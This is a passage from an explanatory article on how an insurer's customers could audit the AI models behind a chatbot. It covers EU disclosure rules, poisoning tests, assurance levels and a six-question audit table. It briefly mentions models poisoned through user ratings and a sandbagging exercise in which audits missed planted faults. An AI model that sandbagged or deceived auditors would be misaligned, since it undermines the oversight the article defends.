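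The EU's AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of the data they trained a model on, and the official template has a question on whether that data included users' interactions with the model. Data-protection law in the EU and the UK also requires companies to tell people what their personal data is used for. A customer could learn from these disclosures that a provider trains on conversations, but still not know how much a thumbs-up counts or how many ratings one account can submit.

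The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines come closer to addressing the security problem. Under them, auditors should confirm that the provider tests its models against attacks, including poisoning, and fixes what it finds. They should also look for a record of changes between versions. But the instruction on poisoning doesn't specify how strong an attack to simulate, so a provider might test whether its filters detect an attacker who controls 10% of the data, even though much smaller attacks have worked in experiments.

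Grading audits by depth would help readers tell thorough audits from superficial ones. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for developers of the most advanced models. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check continuously and use methods meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive them.

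Most customers would probably not know what the levels meant, but the insurer's purchasing department could learn. It might accept the lowest level for a chatbot that only gives opening hours, and require a higher one for a chatbot that tells people whether they are covered. The levels would still describe only the auditor's access and effort, which don't guarantee results, as the sandbagging game showed. An audit report should therefore also give the share of planted faults that the auditor found, if the auditor has measured it.

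### Six questions for an audit

The insurer or its customers could reasonably ask an auditor the following questions. The last column covers only the rules described above, not promises the insurer might negotiate in its own contract.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Access an auditor needs | Does a current rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the service still be there? | A successful test of the fallback; outage records; a list of data centres that both providers use | Contracts, incident records and permission to switch the main model off for a test | Partly. UK and EU financial firms must plan and test for disruption. UK rules bind the provider directly only after designation. The state AI laws don't cover it. |
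| Is it the model I was promised? | A match with a trusted copy, or a signed statement from secure hardware | For an open-weight model, queries and a trusted copy; for a closed one, the provider's cooperation | No. Illinois requires a public report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, but no check that customers actually receive it. |
| Who can change it? | A list of everyone who can alter the weights, instructions or filters, and a log of approved changes | Internal permissions and tamper-evident logs at both the provider and the insurer | Partly. Illinois auditors will assess internal controls related to catastrophic risk. UK rules cover changes to a designated provider's systems. |
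| Can other people's ratings alter my answers? | A comparison of models trained with and without recent feedback; results of realistic poisoning tests | Feedback records, the limits on each account and permission to train copies | No. The Cloud Security Alliance's voluntary guidelines call for poisoning tests. |
| How is my feedback used? | Records that follow a rating from the click to the training data; proof that the provider left out people who opted out | The feedback database, training records and the weight given to each signal | Partly. EU and UK law requires notices about the use of personal data, and the EU requires a summary of training content. Neither has to include the weight of a rating. |
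| Will faults be disclosed? | A comparison of the provider's internal fault log with what it told customers | Internal incident records, test results and complaints | Only for serious cases. The state laws require reports to officials about critical safety incidents. Under DORA, EU financial firms must tell clients about major technology incidents that affect their financial interests. No rule requires a provider to publish every harmful change in a model's answers. |
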